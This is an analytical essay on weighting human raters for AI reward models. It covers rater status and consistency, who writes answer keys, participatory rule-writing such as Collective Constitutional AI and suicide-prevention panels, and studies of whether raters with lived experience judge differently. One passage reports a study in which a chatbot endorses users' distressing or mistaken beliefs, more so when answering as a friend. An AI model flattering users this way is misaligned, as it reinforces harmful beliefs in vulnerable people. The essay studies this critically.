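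Workshop participants largely agreed on who the experts were. In each workshop, the correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them was between 0.68 and 0.94, even where most had heard one another speak for only about a minute. But those ratings did not reliably predict who would give accurate answers, and none of the correlations between status and accuracy was statistically significant.

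The workshops had only 13 to 25 people each and asked five to ten questions, so they could have missed a modest advantage for people with higher status. After discussion, higher-status participants were more accurate in five of the six workshops, though sometimes barely. Status therefore seems to be a weak guide to accuracy. Status here came from professional careers, not experiences of illness or abuse, but a developer who reads raters' accounts of their lives could also make the mistake of trusting whoever has the most impressive story.

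A professional licence is better evidence of judgement than a personal story, because the holder has usually had to pass exams. AI developers already rely on licensed professionals. OpenAI, for example, had 262 physicians write the grading criteria for HealthBench, a 2025 test of models' medical answers. But a licence covers a whole profession, and a rater's weight should depend on the question. A doctor may know the right dose of a drug but have little idea which side effect makes patients stop taking it.

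Combining professionals' votes equally can also make their judgement worse. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals to guess the price range of 90 works. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly putting it above $30,000, but a majority of them did so only 10% of the time. Each professional leaned towards a low price because they knew that expensive works are rare, and taking a majority vote amplified this shared caution. In the same way, raters who know that most advice is harmless could outvote the few who spot a danger. The surprisingly popular rule did better than a majority vote here, as it did when dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were malignant.

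### Consistency as a cheaper test

A developer doesn't need to know any correct answers to check whether raters agree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people in two datasets who had rated the same or very similar items more than once. One person in PRISM rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, one gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. When two prompts meant the same thing, a person's ratings of them differed by more than 30 points about 17% of the time.

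Removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so inconsistency wasn't just random noise that cancels out. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer could not have used those traits to decide whom to remove.

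Consistency is still a poor substitute for accuracy. Someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, and people who usually give high ratings have less room to vary, which may partly explain why the consistent raters were harsher. The three raters who missed subtle blame in the earlier example would also pass a consistency check, because they miss it every time. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is not yet known whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves reward models. For now, a sensible use of consistency would be to remove near-random ratings before deciding which remaining raters deserve extra weight.

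### Who writes the answer key?

The most serious problem with testing raters is that someone has to decide which answers are correct. If the three raters who missed subtle blame wrote the answer key, the two who noticed it would score 80% and lose influence, as they did without a key. If the two wrote it, the scores would be reversed. If the designers wrote it, raters would gain weight by agreeing with them, which is how OpenAI screened its contractors for InstructGPT. Those raters would be in Coyne's extension role, even if the developer called it something else.

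Using only items that everyone agrees on does not avoid this. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that projects reach high agreement scores by removing dissenting annotators or labels. All five raters in the example would also score 100% on a key made of easy items, since they differ only on the subtle ones.

A better option is to test raters on questions whose outcomes are already known. Burgman and colleagues took theirs from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulatory databases, so participants couldn't look up the answers and the organisers didn't have to rely on opinion to score them. A developer could ask a domestic violence service for anonymised cases and have raters predict what happened after someone announced she was leaving. A single case could turn out either way by chance, so the answer key would have to be based on many similar cases. Survivors, caseworkers and everyone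 else would face the same test, and none of them would have written the answers.

Records of outcomes are incomplete too. Carmita Wood left her job because of harassment but told the claims investigator that her reasons were personal. An answer key based on her file would have marked a rater wrong for recognising the harassment. Outcomes are also little help in judging whether an answer sounds like blame. For that, the key has to come from the reactions of people in the user's position, and the developer has to find such people and believe them. The developer therefore still has to check biographies, but only for the few dozen people who supply the key and not for every rater.

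Known answers can also correct a bad starting point in Dawid and Skene's method. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels, instead of a majority vote, to set the initial error rates of two AI classifiers. In the harassment example, this would help only if the human labels covered enough cases of subtle blame and were correct in those cases.

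No later event will show which of two answers about assisted dying was correct. A developer could test how much the choice of answer key matters by having a disability group, a hospice and a religious organisation each write one, then scoring the raters against all three. If the same raters score highest each time, the choice of key makes little difference. If different raters score highest on each key, the scores mostly measure agreement with its author, and the developer should not use them to give anyone extra weight.

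## The case for a say over the rules instead of a heavier vote

Another position is that people with lived experience should help write the model's rules, the tests it has to pass and the instructions its raters follow, instead of choosing between answers. Much of what they know consists of reasons, questions nobody thought to ask and harms nobody foresaw, which they can't express by picking A or B. On this view, they should also have real power over the result.

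Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he has been thinking about suicide. Answer A gives him a helpline number and ends the conversation, while Answer B gives him the same number and offers to keep talking. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, reports that some people with lived experience may avoid helplines for fear of an involuntary stay in a psychiatric hospital. Helplines also sometimes call the police, which can be dangerous for minorities at higher risk of police violence. A rater who knows this may prefer B, but her main objection could be that neither answer explains what might happen if the user calls.

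A heavier vote for B would not convey that objection, and the reward model might learn only that longer answers score better. If raters could write rules instead, this rater might write, "When you recommend a helpline, explain when it would contact the emergency services." That rule would also apply to conversations no rater sees.

### What patients changed in medical research

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the standard account of how much power participants can have, describes eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, people participate in name only. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, let them hear and be heard, but nobody has to act on what they say. Arnstein calls these rungs tokenism. Participants have real power only on the top three: partnership, delegated power and citizen control. A heavier vote is hard to place on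 this ladder because it has a measurable effect on the model, but the rater chose neither the question nor the two answers being compared.

In the Denver Principles of 1983, people with AIDS asked for seats on the boards of the organisations that served them. In 1994, 42 governments meeting in Paris endorsed the greater involvement of people living with HIV. The Global Fund, which finances programmes against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, reserves one of the 20 voting seats on its board for communities affected by those diseases.

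In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Research expects the researchers it funds to involve the public in designing and running studies. Its definition of the public includes patients, potential patients, carers and people from organisations that represent them. These people usually advise the researchers, who make the decisions, but some sit on the committees that choose which studies to fund.

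In a *BMJ* review, Crocker and colleagues (2018) pooled 19 studies of whether this kind of involvement helps clinical trials recruit participants. Involvement raised the odds of enrolling by 16%, enough to lift enrolment from 30% to about 33%. The odds roughly tripled when the people involved had lived experience of the condition under study, and rose by 7% when they did not. That comparison was exploratory, so other differences between the trials may explain some of the gap. Enrolment is also a limited test, because a trial can be easy to join and still be designed around the wrong question.

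Patients have a more direct say at the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which funds American studies comparing treatments. PCORI defines patients to include people with current or past experience of illness, unpaid carers and members of organisations that represent either group. Patient reviewers score funding applications alongside scientists, and PCORI's board makes the final funding decisions.

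Fleurence and colleagues (2014) studied the first round of these reviews. Scientists working alone first scored 480 applications. A second group of 59 scientists, 21 patients and 31 other people with a stake in health care then discussed and scored the applications that went forward. Only 13 of the final top 25 had been in the first group's top 25. We can't attribute all of this change to the patients, because the second group also included different scientists. But patients' and scientists' scores started far apart and moved closer after the discussion. Meeting gave the patients a chance to change the scientists' minds, which a heavier vote would not have done.

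### A constitution from a thousand members of the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the best-known attempt to let outsiders write a model's rules, recruited 1,002 American adults from the general public to help write principles for a chatbot. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers could not select for race, and they screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used a modified version of the online platform Polis, where they voted on each other's statements and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

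The researchers removed duplicates, abuse and demands that training could not meet, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. That left 275 statements. Software then sorted participants by their voting patterns into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other, and gave each statement a score:

score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

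Statements that scored above about 0.72 went into the constitution. The formula gives a large minority something close to a veto, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 76% of participants support it, but it scores only 0.38 and is left out.

Small minorities get no such protection. Suppose ten people in the larger group, which had 708 members, have been held in a psychiatric hospital against their will, and all ten reject the statement "The AI should urge anyone who mentions suicide to call the emergency services." They could lower their group's agreement by at most 1.4 percentage points. They would also be unlikely to form their own opinion group, because the software groups people by their votes on every subject.

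Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and an otherwise identical model on Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The models did equally well on language and maths, and the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. The drop in bias was comparatively large for disability, which the public's constitution specifically mentioned.

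Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 (March 2024) says the company added a principle on disability rights to Claude's constitution as a result of this research. The exercise therefore influenced a product, though Anthropic decided which of the public's ideas to use. It isn't clear whether the principle came from disabled people, because the researchers chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy.

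### Focus groups with four communities

OpenAI also funded ten experiments in public input, which *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (Ganguly and Moats, 2024) summarises. One, from the University of Illinois, sought out underserved communities. Google DeepMind's study *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) did so more directly. It recruited 44 Americans for eight 90-minute focus groups, two each with female, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. The groups discussed conversations between a user and a chatbot. The researchers had chosen most of these conversations because it was unclear whether the chatbot's replies were acceptable.

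In one conversation, the chatbot attributed the shortage of African Americans in technology to unequal access to computers and the internet. A participant said this was partly correct but left out that states "don't provide the same services to black schools". If she had only been able to vote against the answer, the designers would not have known what to add.

In each community's first session, the moderator also asked participants what, in their experience, the sample conversations had missed. The researchers used the replies to prepare the second session. They then turned the discussions into 38 rules and compared them with published rules for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. Rules about impartiality made up about 21% of the communities' list, 4% of Sparrow's and none of Claude's or Llama 2's. Rules about avoiding harmful content made up 11% of the communities'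 list and 30% to 73% of the developers' lists.

Users in general, not only marginalised communities, may want something different from what developers assume. Huang and colleagues' representative sample also put more emphasis on impartiality than Anthropic had. Focus groups with people outside these communities would have helped to settle the question, but Bergman and colleagues ran none. They also recruited participants by identity, not by any particular experience, and did not train a model on the rules. *CALMA* (2025) notes that the researchers chose the sample conversations and organised them around themes set in advance.

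Affected people can help write tests as well as rules. In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), a study of image generators in South Asia, participants suggested what to ask the software to draw. The researchers turned their suggestions into prompts, and three weeks later the participants discussed the resulting images. The participants therefore helped choose the prompts and evaluate the results, whereas a rater usually only evaluates results.

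### Consulting people who have been suicidal

Some developers have begun to ask people with experience of suicidal thoughts for advice. In December 2025 Anthropic said that the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) was bringing together clinicians, researchers and people with personal experience to advise on how Claude should handle conversations about suicide. IASP's *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention*, a page updated in October 2026, describes a taskforce that includes members with lived experience and aims for such people's perspectives to shape all its work.

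Partnership on AI held a two-day workshop at OpenAI's offices in New York in March 2026 for more than 50 people. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, the participants included staff from AI developers and mental health organisations, and people with lived experience of suicide and self-harm. The concerns about police and involuntary treatment came from consultations with people like these.

Other announcements emphasise professional expertise. OpenAI says its council on well-being consists of leading researchers and experts who advise the company. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* reports criticism that none of the council's members specialised in suicide prevention. OpenAI says it also works with a network of physicians (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026). In *An update on our mental health work*, Google's Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) say the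 company's approach is based on research and clinical best practice.

Clinicians know things about suicide that patients don't, such as which treatments have good evidence behind them. But patients who fear involuntary treatment may hide suicidal thoughts, so their clinicians have little chance to learn what would have made these patients speak up. One person's experience isn't enough either, and UMass Chan Medical School's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention and Mental Health Support* (2026) advises developers to include people with a range of experiences, from acute to chronic suicidal despair.

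Anthropic's arrangement seems to be consultation in Arnstein's sense. The people IASP convenes share guidance, while the company's in-house experts help decide how Claude should behave. Anthropic says the partnership will inform its training and product design, but doesn't commit to following the advice or explaining why it rejects any of it.

### Asking raters for their reasons

Developers could also collect raters' reasons during ordinary rating work. *From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which examines 101 papers on annotation, recommends asking raters to explain their choices, add their own labels and describe relevant experiences and beliefs.

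In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this called reflexive annotating. Thirty crowd workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how each had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two adverts, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. Finally, they highlighted the passages that mattered to them, tagged each with the parts of their background that had shaped their reaction, and explained why. Five later gave one-hour interviews.

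The relevant part of a rater's background often changed with the text. One Black woman tagged her gender when criticising the job advert and her ethnicity when criticising the beauty advert. Another rater called the job advert "very fair", then realised that its demand for native English speakers would exclude people who had learned the language perfectly. A promise of "flawless fairness" pleased a woman who was unhappy with her skin, but another woman took it to mean she wasn't pretty enough. A fixed demographic profile would have captured few of these differences.

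Some raters found the task upsetting. One man said remembering his childhood efforts to fit in could be emotional, and a white woman felt guilty about her advantages. A few raters gave almost no explanation, and one wrote only "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret these short answers as a decision to hold back, though some raters may just have been in a hurry.

With reflexive annotating, a developer could give extra weight to a single judgement when the rater says relevant experience shaped it, rather than to everything that person rates. But the tags raters use to report this are not yet reliable enough. One woman tagged her gender after writing mainly about people too poor to afford the beauty product. Raters would also have a reason to claim relevant experience if it gave their judgements more weight.

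The study was small, mostly in English and limited to judgements of fairness. It had no comparison group that rated the texts without the extra questions, so it can't show how much difference the questions made. The researchers also did not train a model on the results. Workers took 32 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour, or about £2.40 per text, including the introductory exercises. At that rate, 5,000 difficult items would cost £12,000, which a large developer could easily afford.

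### Who still decides

*Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane and colleagues, 2022) warns of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make its product look legitimate but keeps control of the decisions. *Power to the People?* (Birhane and colleagues, 2022) argues that including people is not the same as giving them power. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) counts 26 organisations whose guidance encourages involving affected people in order to redistribute power over AI, and finds a disconnect between such guidance and what developers do.

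Developers could answer this criticism by giving up some control in advance. For instance, they could let a panel set its own agenda and block certain rules, and they could publish their reasons whenever they reject its advice. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster and one of Birhane and colleagues' examples, had more control than such a panel would. It collected more than 300 hours of speech from about 2,500 people in ten days and built its own speech recognition tools. Because it controlled the recordings, it was able to refuse to hand them to outside companies. A panel that a developer invites has no such leverage unless its contract provides some.

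Another worry is that professional participants, who sit on one panel after another, come to think like the organisers. Ives and colleagues (2013) argued that training patients to take part in research can remove the lay perspective they were invited for. Kristina Staley replied that patients contribute knowledge from experience, which training doesn't erase. Steven Epstein's history of AIDS activism, *Impure Science* (1996), has evidence for both views. Activists who taught themselves the science won changes to clinical trials, but their expertise distanced them from other activists.

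Standpoint theory gives some reason to value participants who have spent years comparing experiences with others, so a panel should probably keep a few. Fixed terms for the other seats would bring in people who have not yet learned what the organisers expect to hear.

Even if affected people write the rules, someone else has to interpret them. Huang and colleagues merged and reworded the public's statements and left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. For example, if a suicidal user refuses to call a helpline, a rule to respect users' choices conflicts with a rule to encourage them to seek help. The researchers had no direct measure of whether their model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that earlier work had not investigated how closely such models follow particular principles. A panel could reduce this problem by writing test conversations for its rules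 and judging the model's replies before release.

A mistaken rule can also do more damage than one survivor's mistaken rating, because the rule affects every relevant answer while the rating is one among thousands. Some clinicians might worry that explaining when a helpline contacts the police would discourage people who need help from calling. Whether it would is partly a factual question, so the developer should look for evidence before adopting the rule, whoever proposed it.

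The case for giving a group a veto is strongest when a decision mainly harms that group. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) gives the example of a majority voting for a polluting factory over the objections of the people who live at the proposed site. The helpline rule is different because it would affect every suicidal user, including those who disagree with the panel.

### Writing rules and rating answers

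If experienced people can explain what they notice, other raters can learn to notice it too. In the earlier harassment example, 24 of 100 raters understood what was wrong with answer A, and giving each of them a weight of five raised their share of the total from 24% to 61%. Suppose the developer instead gives everyone instructions written by people who have been harassed, and half of the other 76 raters learn to see the problem. Raters who understand it would then hold 62% of the total with equal votes, and the developer would not need to know which raters had been harassed. The instructions might teach far fewer people, but the developer could find out by testing raters before and after they read the instructions.

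Other knowledge, such as the sense that an answer blames the user, is harder to put into a rule. The developer still needs people with lived experience to rate answers for that, with extra weight if their ratings prove more accurate. Those ratings could also show where a rule isn't working.

The two approaches can therefore be combined by giving different people different jobs. In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), the public sets the aims for chatbots' answers about mental health, and experts work out rules to achieve them. People with lived experience could join those experts and influence how the model pursues the public's aims, without getting extra votes on the aims themselves. Raters could then judge answers against the rules. None of the AI projects described here compared a model trained on affected people's rules with one trained on their more heavily weighted ratings, so it is unclear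 which model would learn more from those people.

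## Do raters with relevant experience judge differently, and better?

Giving extra weight to raters with relevant experience will make a reward model more accurate only if their judgements differ from other people's, their experience causes the difference, and their judgements are better. There is good evidence that some groups of raters differ a little, but much less on whether experience is the cause, and very little on whether anyone's judgement is better. Most of the evidence concerns abusive online comments, not chatbots' answers.

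### Three pools rate the same comments

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested whether raters' identities affect their ratings. They used what they call specialised rater pools, groups whose members share an identity. One pool was African American, another was LGBTQ, and a control pool was neither. All the raters were aged 18 to 35 and lived in the United States.

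Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 comments from a defunct platform for discussing news, which produced 382,500 sets of ratings. The researchers chose the comments so that a third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither. Raters said how toxic each comment was and whether it contained an identity attack, an insult, profanity or a threat.

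The table gives the control pool's odds of applying each label divided by the specialised pool's odds, so a figure below 1 means the control pool was less likely to apply the label. It also shows how often two pools' average ratings of a comment were at least one point apart. The toxicity scale had four points and the others had three.

| Label | Odds, control ÷ LGBTQ | Odds, control ÷ African American | Large gaps, LGBTQ and control | Large gaps, African American and control |
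|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) | 12.5% | 12.4% |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Most of the average differences are small, though with this many ratings even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. If the LGBTQ pool marked 10% of comments as identity attacks, an odds ratio of 0.905 means the control pool would mark about 9.1%. The biggest difference was over threats. If the African American pool marked 2% of comments as threats, the control pool would mark about 1.4%.

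Disagreements about individual comments were larger than the differences in the averages, and they ran in both directions. Among comments on which the African American and control pools disagreed sharply, the control pool rated 7.2% toxic and the African American pool 4.5%. So people from a targeted group do not always see more harm, and they may also recognise that something is harmless. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier work in which a widely used toxicity classifier was more likely to flag harmless tweets by drag queens than tweets by known white supremacists.

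Some of these large gaps are probably due to chance, because each pool's average comes from only five people. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, the averages of two groups of five from the same pool would differ by a point or more over 10% of the time. A second control pool would have shown how often that happens, but the study had only one. Comments with large gaps mentioned the two groups more often than comments with no gap (71% against about 49%), which suggests that identity had some effect. But comments about race or sexuality may divide people within every pool, which would produce more gaps by chance.

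The study could also have understated the differences. Before joining a pool, raters had to match the preset answers on at least 75% of 50 screening questions, and they saw an explanation whenever they got one wrong. The vendor then picked the highest scorers. Goyal and colleagues left out ambiguous questions about African Americans and LGBTQ people to avoid dictating the answers. Even so, the screening may have excluded people with unusual ideas of what counts as an insult or a threat, and taught everyone else a common standard.

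### Experience or group membership?

Goyal and colleagues recruited raters by identity, but an LGBTQ rater may never have faced abuse. Kumar and colleagues, who collected the data used in jury learning, asked raters whether they had been the target of toxic content. Those who had were more likely to call a random comment toxic, with odds 1.48 times those of other raters after the researchers adjusted for gender, race, sexual orientation, religion, politics and several other traits. If a rater who has never been a target flags 30% of comments, a similar rater who has been one would flag about 39%.

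Experience therefore seems to matter separately from group membership. Group membership matters too, because LGBTQ+ raters' odds of flagging a comment were 1.64 times those of other raters in the same analysis. The largest effect was for people who considered religion very important, whose odds were 1.84 times those of people who considered it unimportant. Flagging comments more readily doesn't by itself show better judgement, because by that standard developers should give the most weight to devout raters.

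Unlike raters who had been targeted themselves, raters who had seen other people targeted were less likely to call a comment toxic, with odds 0.78 times those of raters who had not. Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets sympathise with other targets, while witnesses may become desensitised or compare each comment with worse ones they have seen. Most targets have presumably been witnesses too. Multiplying the odds ratios for being a target and being a witness gives them odds only 1.16 times those of someone who has been neither.

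The raters answered these questions after rating the comments, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Someone with a low threshold for calling things toxic may also be more likely to describe her own past experiences as toxic. The results may also partly reflect how strict the raters are, which makes no difference when they compare two answers.

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, dealt with strictness by comparing each rater with herself. Their data came from 10,000 people who had rated 50,000 social media comments on ten aspects of hate speech, such as disrespect and calls for violence. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates how hard a question is from how able a student is. In the version used here, the odds that a rater gives a comment rating k instead of the next one down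 are

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

where θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme the aspect is (genocide is more extreme than disrespect), α is how reluctant the rater is to give high ratings, and τ_k is how rare it is to move up to rating k. The researchers estimated α twice for each rater, once from comments targeting white people and once from comments targeting Black people. Subtracting the second estimate from the first removes the rater's general strictness and leaves what they call her lean.

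Among the 4,276 raters who judged both kinds of comment, the median lean was 0.35 for Black raters and −0.03 for white raters. A typical Black rater's odds of giving a higher rating were therefore 1.42 times (e^0.35) as high for a comment targeting Black people as for a comparable one targeting white people. For a typical white rater, the odds were 0.97 times as high.

This is better evidence than a difference in overall strictness, but it is still about raters' race rather than their experience of racism. Liberals were more inclined than conservatives to see hate in comments about Black people, and women were more inclined than men. Race correlated only weakly with politics and gender, so neither pattern arose just because more Black raters were liberal or female. White liberals have not experienced racism against Black people, so political beliefs probably explain part of the difference.

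Sachdeva and colleagues could not detect a lean in most individual raters. That may be because each rater had judged only about six of the relevant comments on average, which is too few to measure one person's lean reliably.

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tried to recruit raters by relevant experience. They wrote 30 ambiguous statements about immigration, religion and gender that a person with direct experience would plausibly read differently. Half of the 104 raters were screened for having relevant experience, and the other half for lacking it. The experienced raters found the statements more personally relevant (3.38 against 2.97 on a five-point scale), but did not rate them as significantly more or less harmful.

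That result is surprising because the statements were chosen to divide these groups. But the sample was small, and disagreements in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the average, as they did with Goyal's pools. The screening for experience was also crude. For statements about gender and sexuality, being a woman was enough to count as experienced, and seven of the 52 raters classed as inexperienced said they had direct personal experience of their topic. The comparison was therefore largely between demographic groups.

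Munir and colleagues also varied whether raters thought about their own lives before rating. Sixty raters first discussed a relevant situation with a chatbot, which turned the conversation into a short first-person story they could consult while rating. They judged the statements more harmful than the other raters did (3.12 against 2.78 out of five) and disagreed with each other more. In a sample of 24 raters' explanations, those who had talked to the chatbot relied on their own experience, group membership or familiarity with such rhetoric 51% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

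Relevance and harm ratings rose more among the raters recruited because they lacked relevant experience. Many of them drew on some other part of their lives, such as their class or where they grew up. So a rater's experience may have little effect unless the task brings it to mind, and a developer who assigns weights based on a sign-up form could give extra weight to experience that raters aren't using. The evidence is preliminary, because raters who had the conversation with the chatbot knew the study was about lived experience, and the chatbot's version of their story may have influenced them.

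### What a group average says about one rater

Even a real difference between groups may reveal little about any particular rater. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men notice that an answer blames a harassed user. If a developer picks one woman and one man at random, there is a 30% chance that only the woman notices and a 20% chance that only the man does. Gender accounts for about 1% of the variation in whether raters notice. Assuming that each woman judges as the average woman does is the ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from facts about their group.

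Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much group traits help predict individual ratings. They trained a model on ratings from 5,002 of Kumar's raters, with a separate layer for each rater, and then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. Because a bigger model might do better anyway, they also tried a version that assigned raters to groups at random.

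Adding the real groups did not significantly improve the predictions, and random groups did about as well. For women's ratings, the model scored 62.23 out of 100 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random ones.

Group traits added nothing in this test, but the model already had about 22 ratings per person on average. The traits could still help predict the ratings of someone who has not rated anything yet, and jury learning's predictions did improve a little when its only information about raters was their groups. The comments also contained all kinds of abuse, and Orlikowski and colleagues expect a rater's group to matter more when the content is about that group.

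The 2025 follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*, supports the same conclusion, as do studies that Munir and colleagues cite. In those studies, researchers described a person's background to a language model and asked it to rate as that person would. The models reproduced only a small part of the variation between real raters.

These studies are a strong argument against giving everyone in a group the same weight, but a weaker one against weighting raters by experience, because Orlikowski and colleagues did not model experiences such as having been harassed.

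### What two people from Chicago recognised

A study needs some standard besides the raters' own opinions to show that experienced raters judge better. *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) came fairly close to having one, because some of its raters' disagreements were about facts.

The researchers wanted software to detect aggression, grief and drug use in posts by young people connected to gangs in Chicago. Through a local violence prevention organisation, they hired a community member and an outreach worker, both African American and in their twenties. The pair and two social work students labelled the same 1,851 tweets, all with pictures. The students had studied the neighbourhoods' history and gang rivalries, spent a week following 20 of the Twitter users, and received feedback on 100 practice tweets.

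The two local experts saw aggression in 13.4% and 20.3% of the tweets, while the students saw it in 2.9% and 4.8%. When the pairs disagreed about aggression, the experts were almost always the ones who had seen it. One student was African American and the other was White, so sharing the young people's race did not lead a student to read the tweets as the experts did.

Interviews showed that the experts recognised, for example, a handmade card as the kind people make in prison, and drawings of faces as portraits of local rappers who had been killed. They could also tell "throwing up" a gang's hand sign, which shows allegiance, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect. Hand gestures explained many of the disagreements between the experts and the students but none of those between the two students, so hiring more students would probably not have revealed what the students were missing.

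The experts were almost certainly better judges of what a hand sign meant, but it is less clear that they were right about how many tweets were aggressive. Patton and colleagues point out that someone the experts knew could die if they missed a threat, which gave them a reason to label a tweet aggressive when in doubt. The students may have been more reluctant to use that label because they wanted to avoid reinforcing stereotypes. The experts also admitted that they sometimes selected the wrong label by accident.

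*The Consensus Trap* says the students "consistently underestimated aggression", but the study had no independent record of which tweets were aggressive. Overestimating aggression also does harm. Patton and colleagues report that misread gestures on Facebook contributed to the arrest of more than 100 young Black men in New York, some of whom were not involved in the crime. One way to find out whose judgement was more accurate would have been to check whether the labelled tweets preceded violence.

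The study also suggests that a developer with few experienced raters could send them mainly the items on which their judgement is likely to differ. After training on only 50 tweets, software that used features of the pictures was much better than chance at predicting where the experts and students would disagree.

Experienced raters don't always see more harm. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Zeerak Waseem compared feminist and antiracist activists with crowd workers and found that the crowd workers labelled tweets as hate speech more often. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the amateurs mislabelling tweets, which assumes that the activists were right. They also cite later work in which a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets in African American English as sexist almost twice as often as other tweets. Activists may know more about racism and sexism than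 most people, but they too can misread people who speak differently from them.

### Disabled raters, clinicians and therapy patients

For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) recruited 190 people to rate 200 social media comments aimed at disabled people. AI models rated the comments as less toxic than disabled participants did, and rated ableism erratically. Disabled people's reactions are a sensible standard for whether a comment hurts disabled people. But when their own ratings are the standard, disabled raters match it by definition, so the study can't show that they judge more accurately than anyone else.

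Professional training is another possible standard. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied answers that GPT-5.6 wrote to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit. They focused on what they call endorsement, where an answer agrees with the user's explanation of events or moral judgement of other people. Endorsement can comfort someone while strengthening a mistaken and distressing belief.

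Two clinically trained raters and 94 members of the public looked for endorsement and other behaviours in the answers. The trained raters agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, but a majority of the lay raters noticed only 18 of them, even though the researchers had told them what to look for. The model endorsed more when answering as a friend than as a therapist, yet the lay raters found both kinds of answer about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of four). A reward model trained on preferences like these would be unlikely to learn to discourage endorsement.

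But the trained raters often disagreed about endorsement. Their agreement score was 0.40 for endorsement and 0.80 for soothing language, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The 30 instances were the ones on which they agreed. Endorsement is also not always a mistake. If a woman tells a chatbot that her boss harassed her, agreeing with her would count as endorsement, while suggesting that he misread her friendliness would count as "reframing", which the therapist version did more often. People who have been harassed might be better than either trained rater at telling when agreement is justified, but the study did not include such a group.

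Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, compared the ratings of 23 therapists with those of 150 ordinary users, many of whom had been in therapy. The researchers took 90 questions from a public counselling website and paired a licensed therapist's answer to each with one by ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Both groups rated the AI answers higher for clarity, support and respect, without being told that an AI had written any of the answers. The therapists also rated the AI answers as more professionally acceptable.

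About 71% of the users had been in therapy. Ratings varied with this experience, but in no consistent way. Compared with people who had never had therapy, those with less than a year of it rated ChatGPT's answers less favourably relative to the therapists' answers. There was no such difference for Gemini. People with more than ten years of therapy were unusually favourable to Llama. With so many small subgroups, some of these results could be chance, and they don't show that more experience of therapy makes people prefer one kind of answer.

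The two groups' agreement about the AI answers doesn't show that those answers were better either. The therapists had written theirs for a public message board, where quality varied, and not for patients they knew. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly rated answer could still do more good, and that nobody yet knows how such ratings relate to the benefits of therapy. Despite their ratings, about three quarters of the users said they would rather get help from a human therapist.

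### When "better" has no agreed measure

Some of these researchers avoid saying whose ratings are right. Munir and colleagues treat different readings of hate speech as legitimate and want training data to preserve all of them. If they are right, hate speech, like assisted dying, has no single correct rating, and supporters of weighting must argue from fairness instead of accuracy.

Sachdeva and colleagues write about "sensitivity" instead of bias because they doubt that hate speech has a single correct label. But they also welcome sensitivity that protects marginalised people and reject sensitivity that supports white supremacy. This moral view about which ratings are better is defensible, but data on how groups differ can't establish it.

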